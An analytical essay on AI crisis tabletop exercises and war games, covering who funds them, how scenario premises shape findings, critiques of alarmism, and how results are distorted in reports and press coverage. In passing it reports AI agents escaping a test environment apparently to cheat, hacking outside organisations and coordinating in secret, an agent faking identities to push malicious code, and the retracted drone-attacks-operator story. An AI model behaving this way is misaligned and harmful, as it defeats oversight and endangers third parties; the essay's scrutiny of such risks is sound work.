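An exercise's premises deserve a closer look when its organiser is campaigning for something. On 30 January 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, and Fairfax County, Virginia, held an exercise at the county's emergency operations centre for public safety leaders, federal officials and AI experts. After presentations that illustrated and forecast improvements in AI, participants discussed scenarios in which AI interferes with emergency services, causing anything from slower responses to long shutdowns. The group's executive director,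 Jason Green-Lowe, said in *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) that the discussions "should be a wake-up call for government officials" because the threat from AI was outpacing preparedness.

He may have been right. An emergency call centre could easily be unready for a flood of convincing fake calls, and the group says its scenarios used AI tools that already existed, so most of the argument about timelines doesn't apply. But the press release doesn't identify any gaps that participants found. It also doesn't report whether they agreed that the threat was outpacing preparedness, or what they had thought before the presentations. The other person it quotes, Brian Fontes of the National Emergency Number Association, was milder. He wanted people to be proactive about AI's promise and to build resilience to its risks.

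The group drew on the exercise again that May in an article for Firehouse.com. The Center for AI Policy's *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* (2025), an excerpt from that article, asks whether a fire crew should respond fully to a tenth report of a burning building after nine fake ones. That is a good question, and a fire chief can work on it without any opinion about superintelligence. The article also calls an emergency system overwhelmed in this way "a crisis in the making" and only a small part of a larger problem. The exercise as described offers much less support for the claim about a larger problem.

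The group had reasons to want an alarming result. In a 2025 appeal for donations, Green-Lowe said its mission was to convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation, and warned that it would have to close unless it raised more money within 30 days. It has since closed. A worrying exercise could have helped it persuade both legislators and donors. The warning about emergency calls may still be true, but these incentives are a reason to ask for the details that the press release left out. Those details would also show how far the findings supported the group's larger aims. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, the founders said they wanted regulation to build the capacity to shut AI projects down, and fake calls made with existing tools don't obviously support that.

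Participants could have learned some of this beforehand, with effort. The press release ends by describing the Center for AI Policy as a nonpartisan research organisation that works through policy development and advocacy. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* describes it as an advocacy organisation, without mentioning research. The press release names no funders. The earlier launch announcement named Lightspeed Grants and mentioned unidentified private donors, but participants would have had to know where to look.

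RAND discloses much more. Smith and colleagues say their centre started the research on its own initiative and paid for it from operating income and gifts. They name eight donors, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supports work on AI risk. They also say donors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

There is no particular reason to doubt that statement, but it covers only part of the problem. Donors can affect what officials hear without changing any findings, because they decide which research centres can afford to run exercises. Someone who thinks human-level AI is fifty years away is unlikely to write scenarios for a centre on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence. But Open Philanthropy also paid for the long debate between AI sceptics and worried experts, which let sceptics make their case.

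Companies also have interests, possibly opposite ones. Google DeepMind, which worked on the game about AI and science, sells AI and would presumably be happy for players to leave impressed by it. Before any exercise starts, players should know who paid for it, which policies the organiser is promoting and who wrote the scenario.

### Which replies answer which objection

Organisers can reply that they are open about their aims. Intelligence Rising's designers say they want to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and RAND says it wants to find out which capabilities and plans the government lacks. This openness answers the complaint that players were misled, but not Levine's worry about a scene that becomes too real, because such a scene could affect even people who know it is invented.

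Organisers can answer the complaint that the premises fix the ending by varying the premises. RAND published a game about superpower crises in 1990, and *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) explains that its designers could run it again with key variables changed. But this answers the complaint only if organisers vary the premise that people disagree about. RAND changed the players between runs of Robot Insurgency and made small adjustments to the scenario, but the culprit was always the AI. A fifth run in which the culprit was a criminal gang would show which recommendations depend on rogue AI. The *AI 2027* team seems willing to try such changes. It has already swapped one worried government for another, and someone involved in the games has encouraged a reader to write a new variant.

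War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes American war games about Vietnam that produced remarkably consistent findings, even though the circumstances, players and design all changed. As early as 1962, players concluded that any American troops sent there would stay for some time. People tend to remember the games that turned out to be right, but agreement between differently designed games is still better evidence than four runs of one design.

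Some defenders argue that games are harder to rig than written studies. One author makes this case on the publisher Macmillan's website, saying that players get emotionally involved, make mistakes and do things nobody planned. This is a fair point about games in which players' choices change the story, but it applies less to an exercise whose second turn is written in advance. The same author notes that an umpire rules out impossible actions. In a game about AI, people disagree about what is impossible, so the umpire has a good deal of power over the result.

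Inviting sceptics addresses the complaint about who is invited, and it also helps with the rulings, because a sceptical engineer can object when one gets the technology wrong. Sceptics are much less able to challenge the main premises, because agreeing to play means accepting them during the exercise. Organisers who want sceptics to challenge the premises should show them the scenario before it is finished.

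The best way to avoid mistaking an assumption for a result is to separate the two in the debrief. After Robot Insurgency, for example, the facilitator could list "AI agents did it" and "they spread around the world" on a board under "We assumed", and "None of us knew who could order a shutdown" under "You found". The group could then cross out any finding that would no longer hold if the culprit were a criminal gang.

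The organiser usually runs the debrief, so it would help if someone with different policy views kept the lists. Players might still leave overestimating how likely the scenario is. To check, organisers could ask them for a probability when play stops and again when the debrief ends.

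## Is the charge of alarmism fair?

People who call AI warnings alarmist may mean that the warnings exaggerate the danger, distract from harms AI already causes, frighten people into doing nothing, or will damage the credibility of those who issue them when the disasters don't arrive. A warning could have one of these faults without the others. The critics are mostly talking about books, forecasts, company statements and news coverage, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a dozen officials playing out a scenario.

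### Do exercises exaggerate the danger?

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenges two of the best-known recent warnings, the forecast *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says both rely on the same sequence of events, in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes far more intelligent than people and turns out to have lethal goals, and he examines each step. His critique is also relevant to the exercises, because the game Adler played and the one in Warsaw were both based on *AI 2027*. But El Louadi describes both works as predicting that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That is too strong for *AI 2027*, which also has an ending in which people keep control.

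In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a broader habit of treating AI as something like a separate species. They compare it instead to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords similarly called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated. But it also said that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks and that early-warning indicators were lacking, which seems more like a reason to hold exercises than to stop them.

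An exercise exaggerates if its story depends on steps that couldn't happen, or if it leaves players thinking the scenario is likelier than the evidence supports. Depicting a disaster isn't enough to make it exaggerated. Nobody has shown that AI games generally have this effect on players' beliefs. Few organisers have asked players for a probability, and nobody knows the correct one to compare their answers with.

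The steps in a scenario are easier to check. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two long-standing critics of environmental doom-saying who claim no expertise in AI. They recommend looking carefully at the pathways to catastrophe, and they expect new risks to resemble old ones more than people admit. By that standard, the weakest part of RAND's Robot Insurgency is the week between its two turns, because RAND did not write out how the agents spread around the world in that time. If it had, an engineer at the table could have said which step would fail.

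### What the incidents of July 2026 change

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped a closed test environment, apparently to cheat on the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the attack at roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent it was testing had invented online identities to pressure a programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused.

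The institute had run exercises about a loss of control at a leading AI company in April and June 2025, and the title of its paper claims vindication. The table compares events in AI crisis scenarios with what happened at Hugging Face.

| Event in a scenario | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| AI agents escape a test and attack an outsider | Yes |
| The victim doesn't know who is responsible | Yes; it announced the attack five days before OpenAI took responsibility |
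| Agents coordinate in secret | Yes, on message boards they had set up |
| Agents copy themselves to outside servers | No |
| Agents seize factories or attack water and power | No |
| People can't stop the agents | No; Hugging Face contained the attack |

Events have now matched the opening of a typical scenario, but not its ending. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents' parameters, the numbers that make up the model, never left OpenAI's computers. Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited. The Institute for Security and Technology has a reason to claim more, but its reading is also restrained. It rates the incidents at Level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (people have fundamentally lost control), and it thinks the agents were fixed on finishing their tasks and had no broader goal.

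An example with invented numbers shows how far the incidents should move a player's estimate. Suppose that in 2025 an official thought there was a 40% chance that AI agents would attack an outside company by 2030, and a 5% chance that, if they did, a catastrophe would follow by then. She therefore put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at 2%. The attack has now happened, so the 40% becomes 100% and her estimate rises to 5%. To raise it further, she needs a reason to think that such attacks are more likely to end in catastrophe than she had supposed.

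Informed people disagree about what the July attack showed. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the independent investigation of the attack, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. She worries that future swarms will hide their tracks better, so that no equally clear warning comes in time. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, draw nearly the opposite lesson. They note that the agents' behavior became public while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm, which they think supports their view that dangers will become apparent gradually. Both sides base their arguments on the agents' clumsiness, but they disagree about whether later systems will be as clumsy, and the incident can't settle that.

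Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. A critic who dismissed the first half hour of an AI exercise as science fiction in 2025 should probably make similar concessions. The incidents offer much less support for the events simulated in an exercise's last half hour.

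### Do they distract from present harms?

The complaint about distraction predates the recent exercises. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that described narratives about existential risk as "fearmongering" and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead. More recent critics say that talk of rogue machines hides ordinary negligence. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says basic engineering practices would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. She argues that attributing intent to the models lets the company escape responsibility while making its products look powerful.

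Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) extends the argument to legislation. She accepts that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication, but thinks their framing leads politicians to the wrong remedies. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. Klonick would prefer incident reporting, independent audits of testing, security standards and clear liability, none of which depends on believing that a model is about to go rogue. Her proposals differ from the bill less than she suggests, because it would also require large AI companies to report safety incidents.

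A scenario writer faces the same choice of framing, though Klonick doesn't discuss exercises. At least two openings fit what happened in July. If the story opens with a brilliant model getting past its safeguards, players will focus on how to stop the model. If it opens with an engineer who switched off the safeguards to run a test, they are more likely to ask who should have checked his work.

The general charge holds only if talk of catastrophe causes people to neglect present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of the charge, which is that such talk increases hype and investment and so distracts from the harm AI does today. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, and even if the talk did attract money, people wouldn't necessarily neglect present harms as a result.

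In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk changes what people care about. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 British participants in the second study. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

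As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
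|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1–10) | not asked | -0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses and adjusted their significance tests for that number. One result out of six points towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk thought present harms would have less impact, but this result narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in the third study, which is the better test because it had 4,800 participants and each rated every statement instead of one of each kind, although none were from Britain. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

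The paper's title is a little stronger than these results justify. In a University of Zurich summary, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is about right. Reading five headlines is also a much weaker intervention than an afternoon of role-play, so a game could have an effect that the headlines didn't.

Institutions may be more easily distracted than individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Officials can worry about several risks at once, but they have limited time for exercises. If a department holds one AI exercise a year and always rehearses an escaped model, it never rehearses what to do when a faulty system cuts off thousands of people's benefits. Nobody seems to have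 measured how departments divide this time, so it remains unclear whether the charge is fair for institutions. Some scenarios avoid the conflict by covering current risks. Emergency services in Fairfax County, for example, discussed attacks that people could carry out with existing AI tools.

### Does fear paralyse people?

The most detailed recent case against frightening people about AI comes from campaigners who think the danger is real. Trippenbach and colleagues, in whose survey messages about existential risk ranked last, give three psychological reasons why such messages fail. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic even if it gets their attention. People also have no personal experience that they can connect with an AI takeover.

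Their survey doesn't test these explanations, since a dull message could rank last as easily as a terrifying one. They also have to explain a well-known exception, the 1983 nuclear war television film *The Day After*, which they count among the films that mobilised the public. They say it worked because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of European cities. If they are right, a game might do better than a pamphlet, because it gives players at least a pretend experience to connect the danger with.

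For decades, psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by describing a threat. In an influential 1992 model, Kim Witte proposed that people who hear such a message first judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them, and ignore the message if they think not. Otherwise, they consider whether some response would work and whether they could carry it out. People who see a workable response try to reduce the danger, while others try to reduce their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

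The main meta-analysis supports part of this. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers covering about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when the message assured people that they could carry out the recommended action and that it would help, but they still worked without that assurance. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the claim that fear generally paralyses people.

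Research on climate imagery is less encouraging. In 2009, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported two studies in which frightening images and symbols attracted people's attention but generally failed to engage them personally. Images connected with everyday concerns were more engaging. Faranda and colleagues cite this work for the claim that very dire messages can make people fatalistic.

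The two findings may differ because of what people could do about the threat. Much fear-appeal research is about health, where the message might recommend a vaccination. People can't protect themselves from climate change so directly, and an ordinary citizen can do even less about an AI system escaping from a company's servers.

Fear is a more reasonable tool with officials than with the public, because an official may be able to do something about the threat. She can find out who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, or get a telephone number added to a plan. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better for actions people need to take only once, so a single assignment of this kind is a sensible way to end a frightening session. A game in which every move fails and the debrief covers only how badly it went is closer to the situation in which Witte expected people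 to protect themselves from the fear. Even then, the evidence points more to a smaller benefit than to a counterproductive effect.

Players can leave a simulation with hope. World Climate players, who saw better pledges lower the temperature, became more hopeful as well as more worried, whereas players of the British climate story game felt more helpless. Organisers of AI exercises could easily measure this by asking players whether they can name something they could do. They will learn less about people put off by the subject, most of whom will have declined to take part.

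### When an exercise is too comforting

Critics of alarmism say little about exercises that leave players less worried than they should be. The surviving Arctic ice in the tipping-point game may have had this effect. Someone who won the "Plan A" game could also come to believe that the real American government would cope as well as the fictional one.

A subtler problem is that players may rehearse a response that wouldn't be available in a real crisis. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that when Hugging Face was attacked in July, it could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. The Trump administration had reportedly made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before releasing them. A team that had practised for this attack a month earlier would naturally have called in the best American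 model. The facilitator would probably have allowed it, and everyone would have learned to depend on a model they couldn't use in the real attack.

Scenarios also tend to begin when somebody at the company notices that a model is misbehaving. Anthropic found its three incidents only when it went back through 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April, so for about three months nobody knew there was a crisis to respond to. Hugging Face did notice its intruder, but it is an AI company that uses AI in its own defences, which the Institute for Security and Technology suggests may have made detection easier. An exercise that gives a regional hospital the same early warning overstates the hospital's ability to detect an intruder.

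Reassurance is sometimes justified. A hospital that switches off its network for an hour and treats its patients from paper records has good reason to feel more confident. But an exercise can give false reassurance when a response works only because the facilitator says it does. Before the debrief ends, players could go through each action that saved them and name the person who would carry it out, the legal power that person would use and the last time anyone tried it. If they can't name all three, the action should go on the list of problems, even if it won the game.

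### Do vivid scenarios cost organisers their credibility?

If officials hear about an AI catastrophe every year and none arrives, they may stop attending exercises. Participants may also find a scenario too far-fetched during the exercise itself. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that Hollywood stories make people associate an AI takeover with superhero villains, and one participant in the satellite experiment found a much milder story too "doomsday" to believe. The charge of alarmism is a plausible prediction, but it is hard to find evidence that a dramatic exercise has damaged an organiser's standing.

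Recent events have helped the organisers for now. The Nation argues that the incidents have discredited people who deny the risk, and two of the most prominent sceptics have publicly revised their views. But organisers now risk claiming too much. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, complains that commentators panicked and accepted the industry's story about powerful agents, when later reporting showed that OpenAI had not properly restricted them. An organiser who tells officials that the events of July proved the whole scenario right invites the same criticism, and may then find it harder to interest them in the part that did happen.

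The risk to an organiser's credibility also depends on whether the scenario was presented as a rehearsal or a forecast. A fire drill is not a prediction, so a warden loses no credibility when the building doesn't burn down. *AI 2027* makes dated predictions, and an exercise that presents those dates as a forecast also risks being wrong. If AI has not surpassed humans by January 2028, a facilitator who used the scenario as a rehearsal can change the year, but one who told players that events would probably unfold this way will have to explain why they didn't.

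## How do results reach officials, the press and the public?

Far more people hear about an AI exercise than take part in one. An official may read a one-page summary and a voter may see only a headline, and neither can ask the players what they meant. Each time the results are summarised, someone leaves out details, often starting with those a reader needs to judge the result, such as who played and what the organisers assumed.

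### From a conversation to an after-action report

An after-action report is the organiser's written account of an exercise, its findings and its recommendations. RAND's Day After AGI series is a good example because RAND publishes these reports and explains how it writes them. The exercise format predates the current interest in AI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation before they applied them to attacks on information systems. The players in the information systems study included senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry. RAND wanted to help build a national consensus on strategy, a more ambitious aim than finding out what players think.

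Smith and colleagues turned four runs of Robot Insurgency, the scenario in which AI agents attack Los Angeles, into a report. A notetaker at each two-hour session recorded the issues players discussed, the "capabilities" they wanted the government to have, and the "playbooks", or response plans, they thought it should write. The notes included needs that players only implied. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then reviewed the notes and picked out the judgments most central to the discussions. They identified seven key issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks.

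One of these capabilities, targeted shutdown, began when the players asked whether the government could shut down only the most dangerous machines. The analysts wrote that the government would need to know which machines were in use, work with the companies responsible for them and perhaps have shutdown switches and manual backups. Targeted shutdown then became the first capability on the list and the third playbook.

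That inference is reasonable, since a government that can't answer the question should probably look into it. But when players in two of the runs discussed putting shutdown switches in large numbers of products, they also raised concerns about security and civil rights, and an official who reads only the headings will see the proposal but not those concerns.

The researchers' questions also affect what goes into the report. Smith and colleagues wanted to learn what players were trying to understand, which capabilities they wished for and which playbooks they thought somebody needed to write. If a group had decided that existing agencies could cope, the notetaker would have had little to record about capabilities or playbooks. These questions tend to produce a list of things for the government to build, whatever the scenario.

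Smith and colleagues usually give the number of runs in which a point came up, but not the number of people who agreed with it, so "many participants" could mean ten people or forty. A report's opening summary can omit even the number of runs. In the body, players in one run point out that rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so the government would need a secure way to communicate. In the key takeaways, "many participants" say that the country would need secure communications and backup systems. This takeaway combines two points, and players did discuss backup systems in all four runs. But the largest run had 14 players, so according to the body, at most 14 of the 50 participants were present when the point about communications came up.

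### Adding the runs together

The report also doesn't say in which run participants raised the problem of compromised networks. This matters because one run consisted entirely of officials and the others mostly of analysts. If officials raised it, they may have been drawing on what they knew about government systems, whereas junior analysts were more likely to be reasoning from the scenario.

Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario and the players' options across the four runs, based on earlier runs, to sharpen the discussion. This is a sensible way to improve an exercise, but it makes agreement between runs harder to interpret. If players in the first run ask for something and the organisers then add it to the options for the second, its appearance in both runs is weaker evidence that people would think of it unprompted. The report does not list the changes, so readers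 can't tell whether this happened.

A report that combines several runs is much more informative when it preserves the players' disagreements than when it only lists the most popular proposals, because readers can see which advice follows from which belief. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then says it has already succeeded and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. According to the summary, the recommendations depended on these judgments.

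Later reports combine more games, with more varied scenarios. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games, and its scenarios include one about energy on the Korean Peninsula and another called Cyber Surprise. If players facing such different crises ask for the same thing, the request is less likely to be a product of one script. But all the scenarios come from the same organisation, and in all of them AI advances faster than governance, so the games can't show whether players would have the same concerns if governance kept up.

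Like the report on loss of control, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games. Both reports include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, and their dates overlap, so some games probably count towards both totals. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games, some of which may also appear in the report on loss of control, which includes a European energy scenario. The number of separate games is therefore probably lower than 69, the sum of the three figures.

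Large totals can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Rich Girven, introducing the series for RAND, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 "player hours". At two hours a session, that is about 700 seats, or 13 or 14 per run. People in the same room influence one another, and some may have played more than once, so the sessions provide fewer than 700 independent opinions. Girven writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", but he also describes the sessions as a growing empirical base on how people reason about AI policy. Both descriptions can be right, because the sessions are evidence of how the people RAND invited talk through crises that RAND wrote, but not of how likely those crises are.

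### From what players said to what the government should do

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, acted as the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI's safety and effect on jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Notetakers filled in a standard template, and the researchers looked for themes that recurred across the games.

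The online summary separates the takeaways from what "the authors recommend", so readers can see who is giving the advice. The takeaways mix different kinds of claim. One is that players struggled to work out who was behind the campaign and decide on a response quickly enough to be useful, which a notetaker can observe. Another is that players "found" that hostile messages succeed because their targets already distrust the government and AI companies. The players may believe this, and it may well be true, but they could not have found it out by playing, because the scenario was written so that the campaign exploited existing grievances. Finding it out would require studying people who had received such messages.

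The recommendations go further still, and include retraining workers, teaching people about AI, tightening cooperation on export controls and diversifying supply chains. A game can show that players worry about public distrust of AI, but not that retraining would reduce it. The report on economic and societal impacts similarly recommends developing and testing ideas such as a shorter working week and a universal basic income, after players in nearly every game warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. Testing is a modest request, and there may be good economic arguments for it. But those arguments have to come from research on work and welfare, because nobody in the games lost a job or received a basic income.

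Smith and colleagues were more cautious in 2025. They called their report an "initial view" and said that their list of capabilities was not exhaustive and that the capabilities might be worth developing. They put off judging which policies were best until they had enough runs of a single scenario, but did not say how many would be enough. The Societal Warfare report makes recommendations after seven runs. The five RAND researchers who wrote it are entitled to use their own expertise, and their advice may be good, but officials should treat it as the advice of people who watched the games rather than as something the games established.

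Busy officials may never reach these qualifications. The web summary of Robot Insurgency does keep an important one, that the players' pessimism depended on how far the agents had spread in the scenario. It mentions the four runs but not how many people played, or that most of them were analysts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes its participants better. One sentence in the opening paragraph of its summary says that 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts took part in ten exercises about an AI-generated virus, though a breakdown by group would have been more informative.

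### Frank talk and outside checking

RAND does not name the players in Robot Insurgency. It says that officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies were invited, and that the former officials included deputy secretaries. Its table of players combines current and former officials, so readers can't tell how many of the 17 were still in office.

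Participants would probably be less candid if they expected a report to name them. A Treasury official might not say during a game that her department has no plan for a week without electronic payments, and a diplomat might not suggest sharing secret information with China to contain an escaped model. If they stuck to official policy instead, the organisers would learn only what they could have read on a government website.

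The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the organiser's account. They can't ask the Treasury official whether she meant that no plan exists or only that she had never seen one. They also can't check whether the notes support the findings, or whether another analyst would have chosen different findings. Peer reviewers can check the reasoning, but if they see only a draft, they can't tell what its writers left out.

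The sensitive information is usually who said what, so organisers can normally publish the scenario, the briefing, the options they offered and the notetaker's template. The exception is a scenario that contains dangerous technical detail, as one about engineering a virus might. Organisers could also show anonymised notes to a researcher from another institution, under a confidentiality agreement, and ask her to list the main findings before she reads the organisers' own. If the two lists differed a great deal, readers would learn that the findings depended heavily on who wrote them up.

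In the Robot Insurgency run that had only one official, attributing a remark to "an official" would identify the speaker to anyone who knew the guest list. The organisers could instead compare what officials and analysts tended to say across all four runs.

Many results never appear in a public report. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, for example, wrote some of theirs only for clients. A client can be better informed than the reader of a published report, because its staff attended the exercise and can question the facilitator. The same is true of an official who gets a closed briefing. But if she tells a colleague that "the exercise showed we have six hours to respond", he has no published report in which to check whether the six hours came from an engineer who took part or from the script.

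Nobody edits players' own posts to suit the organiser, but each post gives only one person's view, so several accounts of the same session are more useful. The online group's posts about their failed AI treaty show that a new player was confused about the rules. Readers of a polished report might have learned only that a company violated the agreement.

### Three versions of a closed exercise

Outsiders learn least when an AI company runs an exercise internally and publishes neither the scenario nor the findings. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. Ya Libnan reposted the story as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). The executives thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water, and they planned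 mainly for the political reaction. The attack might come from a swarm of rogue agents or from a person misusing an available model. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, and said that these "are not treated as inevitable".

The story changed as other outlets repeated it. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* goes on to describe "scenarios of a runaway AI wreaking havoc", leaving out the human attacker, who was one of the two possibilities in the original. The Western Journal's *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'* adds a meeting. Axios had said that executives at several companies were making plans, but not that they were making them together.

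The word "inevitable" has some basis, because Axios wrote that many leading AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is coming. But Axios was describing opinion in the industry, while OpenAI's statement was about how it treats the scenarios in its exercises. The Western Journal quotes the statement further down, so a careful reader could notice the difference. Someone who saw only the headline would think the heads of the AI companies had met and agreed that disaster was certain.

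A published scenario would have let reporters check some of this and helped readers judge the companies' motives. According to the repost, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and executives want to shape the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster. If an executive tells a senator that the company's exercises showed a certain law would fail, the senator should ask to see the scenario, because the company that wrote it would also have to obey the law.

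### "Validates growing alarm"

The coverage of Intelligence Rising is easier to check, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues published a paper. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* opens by saying that the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. But the paper reports what three facilitators recalled of a game whose design favours a race, so a race in most sessions doesn't validate that alarm. It would be more accurate to say that the three facilitators became more worried about AI races after running the game for four years.

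Axios does not mention where the findings came from or how the game's design favours a race. It accurately quotes the paper's main claim about companies, and also reports the paper's conclusion that AI's development could take wildly different paths. A game that can end in so many ways offers little support for the particular fear in the article's opening sentence.

Axios makes a smaller mistake about the online version of the game. It reports that the creators consider the results of the board game more instructive. In the remark that follows, Ross Gruetzemacher says only that in-person games are more engaging, which matches what the facilitators wrote in the paper. Greater engagement means that players pay more attention, which doesn't show that the results are better evidence.

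The article also reports that Gruetzemacher would like to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration, to help them "realize" that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination. He already has a view about what these players should learn, and he states it openly. If an administration official later left a session convinced that coordination was necessary, a reporter who had read the article could ask how far the facilitator had steered the official toward that view.

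### A drone that attacked nobody

In the best-known case of this kind, the press reported a military simulation that had never taken place. The Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023 about the future of air combat. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) summarised it for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, and warned that their article was only a snapshot of an event with nearly 70 speakers.

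One of the speakers was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of testing AI for the US Air Force. On 1 June, Simon Willison (2023) copied the write-up's account of his talk onto his blog. In that account, an AI-enabled drone in "one simulated test" had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each attack. The AI had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome, so it treated the human's refusals as obstacles and attacked the operator. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), a widely shared tweet added that the drone, after learning not to attack people, destroyed the communication towers so that nobody could tell it to stop.

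The next day, the society added a correction. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson gave Full Fact a slightly different explanation, saying that the service had run no such simulation and that people seemed to have taken Hamilton's comments out of context. Full Fact said that it couldn't verify every simulation the Air Force might have run, but that no evidence for this one remained.

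Several outlets corrected their stories quickly. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* says that Jalopnik had itself repeated the claim. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* puts the correction above the original article. But that page's web address still describes a drone going rogue and killing its simulated operator, and the address of Vice's corrected story also contains the original claim. Anyone who had shared the first version would have had to check the story again to learn that it was wrong.

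Hamilton also said that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome". His claim is reasonable, since researchers had worried for years about AI systems that treat human control as an obstacle, and a thought experiment is a good way to explain that worry. But a thought experiment can't show that a particular system behaved that way, and the story seemed like news because it appeared to report a real case. The correction removed that evidence but didn't change Hamilton's reasoning.

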